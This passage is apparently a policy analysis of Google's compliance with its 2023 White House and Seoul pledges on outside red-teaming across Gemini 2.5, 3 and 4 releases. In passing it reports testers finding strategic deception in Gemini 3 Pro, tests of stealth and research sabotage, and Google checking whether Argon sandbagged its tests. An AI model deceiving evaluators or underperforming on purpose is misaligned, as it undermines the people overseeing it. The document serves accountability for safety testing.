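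The Seoul text is stricter than the White House pledge about timing and looser about outside testing. Companies agreed to assess a model's risks "before deploying" it, which the White House's numbered list does not state explicitly. They agreed only to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part. A company that used no outside testers and openly said so would keep this part of the Seoul commitments but break the White House pledge. Refusing to discuss outside testers would break the Seoul commitments, even if the company had hired good ones and done the red-teaming that the White House asked for.

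Google's refusal in April to say whether UK AISI had tested 2.5 Pro therefore counts against it under the Seoul commitments, not under the first White House commitment. PauseAI calls the refusal an explicit violation, and accuses Google of violating only the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment. That distinction is fair, because Google took five months to confirm the institute's role but says it did assess the risks first. The Seoul text lets companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but it is hard to see how saying whether a government institute had tested the model would do either. Google told Fortune and TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul.

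The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. They also asked it to name its outside testers and give the dates of their work, and those dates alone would have settled most of the argument over 2.5 Pro.

### Deep Think, August 2025

By the time of the letter, Google had already handled one release better. Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that works on several possible answers at once. When Google announced it, SecurityBrief reported, Google said it was taking extra time for safety tests and expert advice and would give the model to trusted testers before releasing it widely.

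Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on August 1, includes the results of the framework's tests. Seven outside experts and eight Google experts red-teamed the model on scenarios where an attacker with few resources tries to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They estimated that in some stages the model would help substantially more than a web search. Largely because of their judgment, Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold for these weapons and that the critical level could not be ruled out. It launched the model with extra safeguards, including monitoring for misuse. This is very close to what the pledge describes, because outside experts examined the model before its release and their findings changed how Google released it.

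However, the specialist groups in Google's regular outside testing programme had not finished when Google released the model. Google gave only "interim" results on weapons and hacking, and wrote that safety testing for deception was "still ongoing". It did not name any of the groups. Google had also released 2.5 Pro before all of its outside testers finished, but this time it disclosed the unfinished testing in the model card.

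## Gemini 3 and Gemini 4: outside testing from late 2025 to 2026

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published the results of its tests for severe risks the same month, including findings from outside groups. This was a clear improvement over the long wait for the Gemini 2.5 Pro report. But Google's rules still let the company decide when to involve outsiders, which the pledge does not allow.

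### What Google's own rules require

Google has revised its Frontier Safety Framework several times since May 2024. Version 3.1, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), lists involving external parties "where required or appropriate" as one of the core components of such a framework. Google also writes that it will bring in outside experts "as needed" when a model nears a dangerous level of capability, and that it "may engage" governments and others where appropriate. Google could follow all of these rules and still release a model without outside testing, unless a law required it.

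The pledge is stricter because it applies to "all major public releases" of models in scope. Google can't exempt one of those releases by deciding that the model doesn't need outside testing.

On testing by Google's own staff, the framework is firmer than the pledge's numbered list. Google must assess a new frontier model before its "first external deployment". That closes the gap that had let it release 2.5 Pro on the strength of an earlier model's results. There are two exceptions:

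- Later versions: an update such as Gemini 3.1 needs a new assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.
- Low-risk deployments: Google may skip the assessment when it gives a model to, for example, a small number of trusted testers.

The framework now covers harmful manipulation in addition to its earlier risk areas, but it still doesn't cover self-replication. Google writes that any assessment will look at tool use, and it leaves bias to its other policies. Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) describes the work under those wider policies as "scaled evaluations and red teaming" of models and products. This is evidence that Google has a testing programme, but it doesn't show who tested which model.

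### What outsiders found in Gemini 3 Pro

According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company used specialist groups that chose their own methods, from structured tests to open-ended red-teaming. Their findings covered six subjects, which Google also tested itself.

| Risk | Outside groups | Google's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | The model could save trained users time. It gave less trained users little help and sometimes hindered them. | Little help beyond what the web offers, mostly saved time |
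| Radiological and nuclear weapons | "Moderate" potential for misuse, the second-lowest of four grades | Minimal help; nuclear answers were accurate and usable but contained little new |
| Cyberattacks | Faster than people at some well-defined tasks, weaker on hard ones | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, but none of 13 newer and more realistic ones |
| Manipulation | Few overtly harmful answers to about 75,000 prompts on extremism and harm to democracy | Swayed people more than flashcards did on most measures, but no more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did |
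| Sabotage of AI research | Better at it than earlier Gemini models, but unreliable on complex tasks | Well below the alert threshold on a benchmark of research tasks |
| Deception | A "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances | Passed 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth |

Google judged the outside results on weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage consistent with its own. The match is less clear for radiological and nuclear weapons, where the outside testers' grade was "moderate" and Google's red team found minimal help. The two groups may have measured different things. Google's testers assessed what the model added to a web search, so a model that accurately repeated dangerous but public information would score low on their test but could still have some potential for misuse. Google published only a few sentences on the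 outside tests, too little for a reader to check this explanation.

On manipulation, the outside testers looked at how often the model produced harmful material. Google's main conclusion, that the model was not near the alert threshold, came from its own study of whether the model could change the beliefs and behaviour of 610 people. The outside tests complement that study, as Google noted, but they did not check its conclusion.

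The finding on deception was the most troubling. Google's experts accepted that users might meet deceptive behaviour in rare cases when the model worked as an agent, but they thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at stealth and at working out its own situation. Google DeepMind had already used this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of that argument, carried out with only limited contact with Google, and reports "important concerns". The reviewers assessed an argument and did not attack a model, so their work was not red-teaming, but it weakens Google's grounds for treating the deception finding as tolerable.

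Google's cyber tests also covered tool use, because the model could run commands and Python scripts and search the web. The risks in the report did not include self-replication.

### Timing and access

The outside groups tested a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. Google then checked the final version and found no material change in its capabilities. Google drew on the outside findings when it decided that the model had not reached any critical level, and it therefore deemed the model acceptable for deployment. This is much better evidence of outside testing before release than Google offered for 2.5 Pro.

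In other ways, Google disclosed less about Gemini 3 Pro than it had about 2.5 Pro. Its summary of the outside testing omits how long the work took and what type of access the testers had, so it is hard to tell how much weight the findings deserve.

Google also drew on a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted physical laboratory work relevant to a biological threat, some with help from language models and others with only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated the trial and paid part of its cost. Such a trial can show whether a model's advice helps someone do the work, which written questions cannot. But the results were preliminary, and the Gemini model tested was 2.5 Pro, so the trial supports Google's general view of the risk more than its conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro.

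### The missing names

In the report, Google refers to its testers as "third party evaluator(s)", so it is unclear whether there was more than one. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who tested its models, including Gemini 3. Google had given TIME the same three names that August. Google DeepMind did not say which tests each of them ran. Apollo specialises in deceptive behaviour, so it probably ran the deception tests, but this is a guess.

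A critic writing in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter could not see why the report left out the testers' names. If Google named them, the critic argued, they could confirm its basic account on the day of release, even if their own detailed reports took longer. Naming the testers would not require Google to publish dangerous details, and the December post makes it hard to argue that the names had to stay secret.

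One developer's entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) shows that fuller disclosure is possible. It lists nine outside testers and what each of them examined. METR, an independent evaluator, tested for "rogue replication", which is close to the self-replication in the pledge. According to the entry, the longest continuous access for an outside tester was between two and three weeks.

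In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described "double-blind" evaluations, which are meant to address a different weakness in outside testing. Normally, an outside evaluator has to show the company its test questions, or the company has to hand over the model's weights. Double-blind evaluations run inside a sealed computing environment, where cryptographic checks confirm that Google can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the weights. This makes it harder for a company to prepare a model for a particular test, deliberately or by accident, but it doesn't make public who ran the test or what they found.

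### Gemini 4 Argon: a staged release

Google released its next flagship in stages. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on September 30, 2026, as "rolling out soon". *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported in Android Authority that Google was starting with a very limited group of testers who worked on cyber defence. Paying subscribers would get access once Google was convinced the model was robust enough.

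The early users came through Google's Fairwind Program, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Google reported that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. On October 13, Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could now use the model. Two hours later, Google published a post on its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The full safety report is dated October 2026.

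If the report appeared with the safety post, it came out 13 days after the first limited release and on the same day as the public release. The public release is the fairer date to use, because Argon's first two weeks were much closer to a real trial than the "experimental" release of 2.5 Pro was.

The trial still carried risk because Google gave the early users a model without its usual guardrails, and a model that can find a serious flaw in hospital software could also help someone exploit one. The framework's exception for trusted testers applies only to low-risk deployments, and the group's small size would hardly be enough to put this trial in that category. External red-teamers look for weaknesses and dangerous abilities in the model itself, whereas Fairwind's members were looking for weaknesses in other software, so outsiders' use of the model doesn't by itself count as red-teaming.

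### Outside testing in the Argon report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and has an overview of the independent testing, followed by separate parts on outside tests for three risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Outside testing is therefore a regular part of how Google assesses misuse, despite the framework's looser wording. Each of these parts is only about a page long, while Google's own assessment of manipulation is eleven pages. An outside group can report an important finding in one sentence, as with the deception result for Gemini 3 Pro, but a page leaves little room to explain a method well enough for others to judge it.

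In the chapter on weapons, Google also considers whether Argon recognises tests and deliberately underperforms in them. A model that did this would make the results of both Google's and outside red teams too reassuring.

The pledge's other risk areas are harder to match to the report. Manipulation is a societal risk, but it differs from bias and discrimination, which the pledge names. Self-replication would fit best in the long chapter on loss of control, where Google concludes that Argon automates some parts of AI research but does not significantly speed it up from end to end. The parts of that chapter on capability levels, research automation and loss-of-control risk have no heading for self-replication or outside testing. This is weak evidence that Google left them out, since it may discuss either subject under a broader heading. If no outsiders tested Argon for loss of control, that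 would be a step back from Gemini 3 Pro, whose outside testers examined sabotage and deception.

### Carbon and Neon

Google introduced two more Gemini 4 models within seven weeks of announcing Argon. Carbon went to selected users on October 28, and Neon followed on November 18. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, ranked Carbon first when it appeared and Neon third overall.

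The outside tests of Argon don't show that anyone outside Google tested Carbon or Neon, and Google's rules don't guarantee separate tests for them. If Google treats the two as later versions of the same model, each needs a new assessment only under the conditions that apply to an update like Gemini 3.1. Even then, the framework lets Google decide whether to use outside testers. Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the Artificial Analysis index, which looks like one of the "material increases in performance" that should at least make Google consider a new assessment.

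The scope clause is better read as fixing the threshold at the July 2023 level, so the pledge covers Neon even though it ranked third. If the threshold instead rose with each new leading model, Google would oddly owe the full red-teaming regime for neither Carbon nor Neon. Carbon would be exempt because it was not released publicly, although it led the industry, and Neon because it was not the leader.

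Frequent releases also make outside testing harder. Google could still give outsiders as much time with each new model as they had with 2.5 Pro, but it would need more testers to run tests in parallel, or it would have to give testers access earlier.

### Does the pledge still apply?

The companies meant their promises to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. By the time Argon was released, two laws covered some of those issues.

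Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. A voluntary code of practice that Google signed does call for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a company looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The code may be one of the cases Google meant by "where required" in its framework.

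California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after the release of Gemini 3 Pro but before Argon. It requires more disclosure than the pledge. By the time a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require outside evaluation, so a developer that reported none could still comply.

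Google could argue that these laws have ended the pledge. The expiry clause refers to regulations that cover the same "issues", not ones that impose the same duties, and it does not specify which government must make them. Both laws deal with severe risks from advanced models, and the European one expressly requires adversarial testing.

But the companies offered the pledge to the US government as a stopgap until binding rules could replace it. A European law and a state law are doubtful replacements for a national promise, and neither requires outside red-teaming for every major release. If they ended the pledge, Google could drop its most demanding promise even though no law had replaced it. The better reading is that the promise of outside testing still stands. The case that the pledge has expired is stronger for reporting, because SB 53 sets a deadline for it and the pledge does not.

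The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is also voluntary, so it does not change this. Reuters reported on December 3 that Google and five other companies had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The auditors could make Google's claims about its own testing easier to check, but they might only examine whether the company followed its procedures, without trying to make the model do something dangerous. Google would still need outside red-teamers to keep the 2023 pledge.
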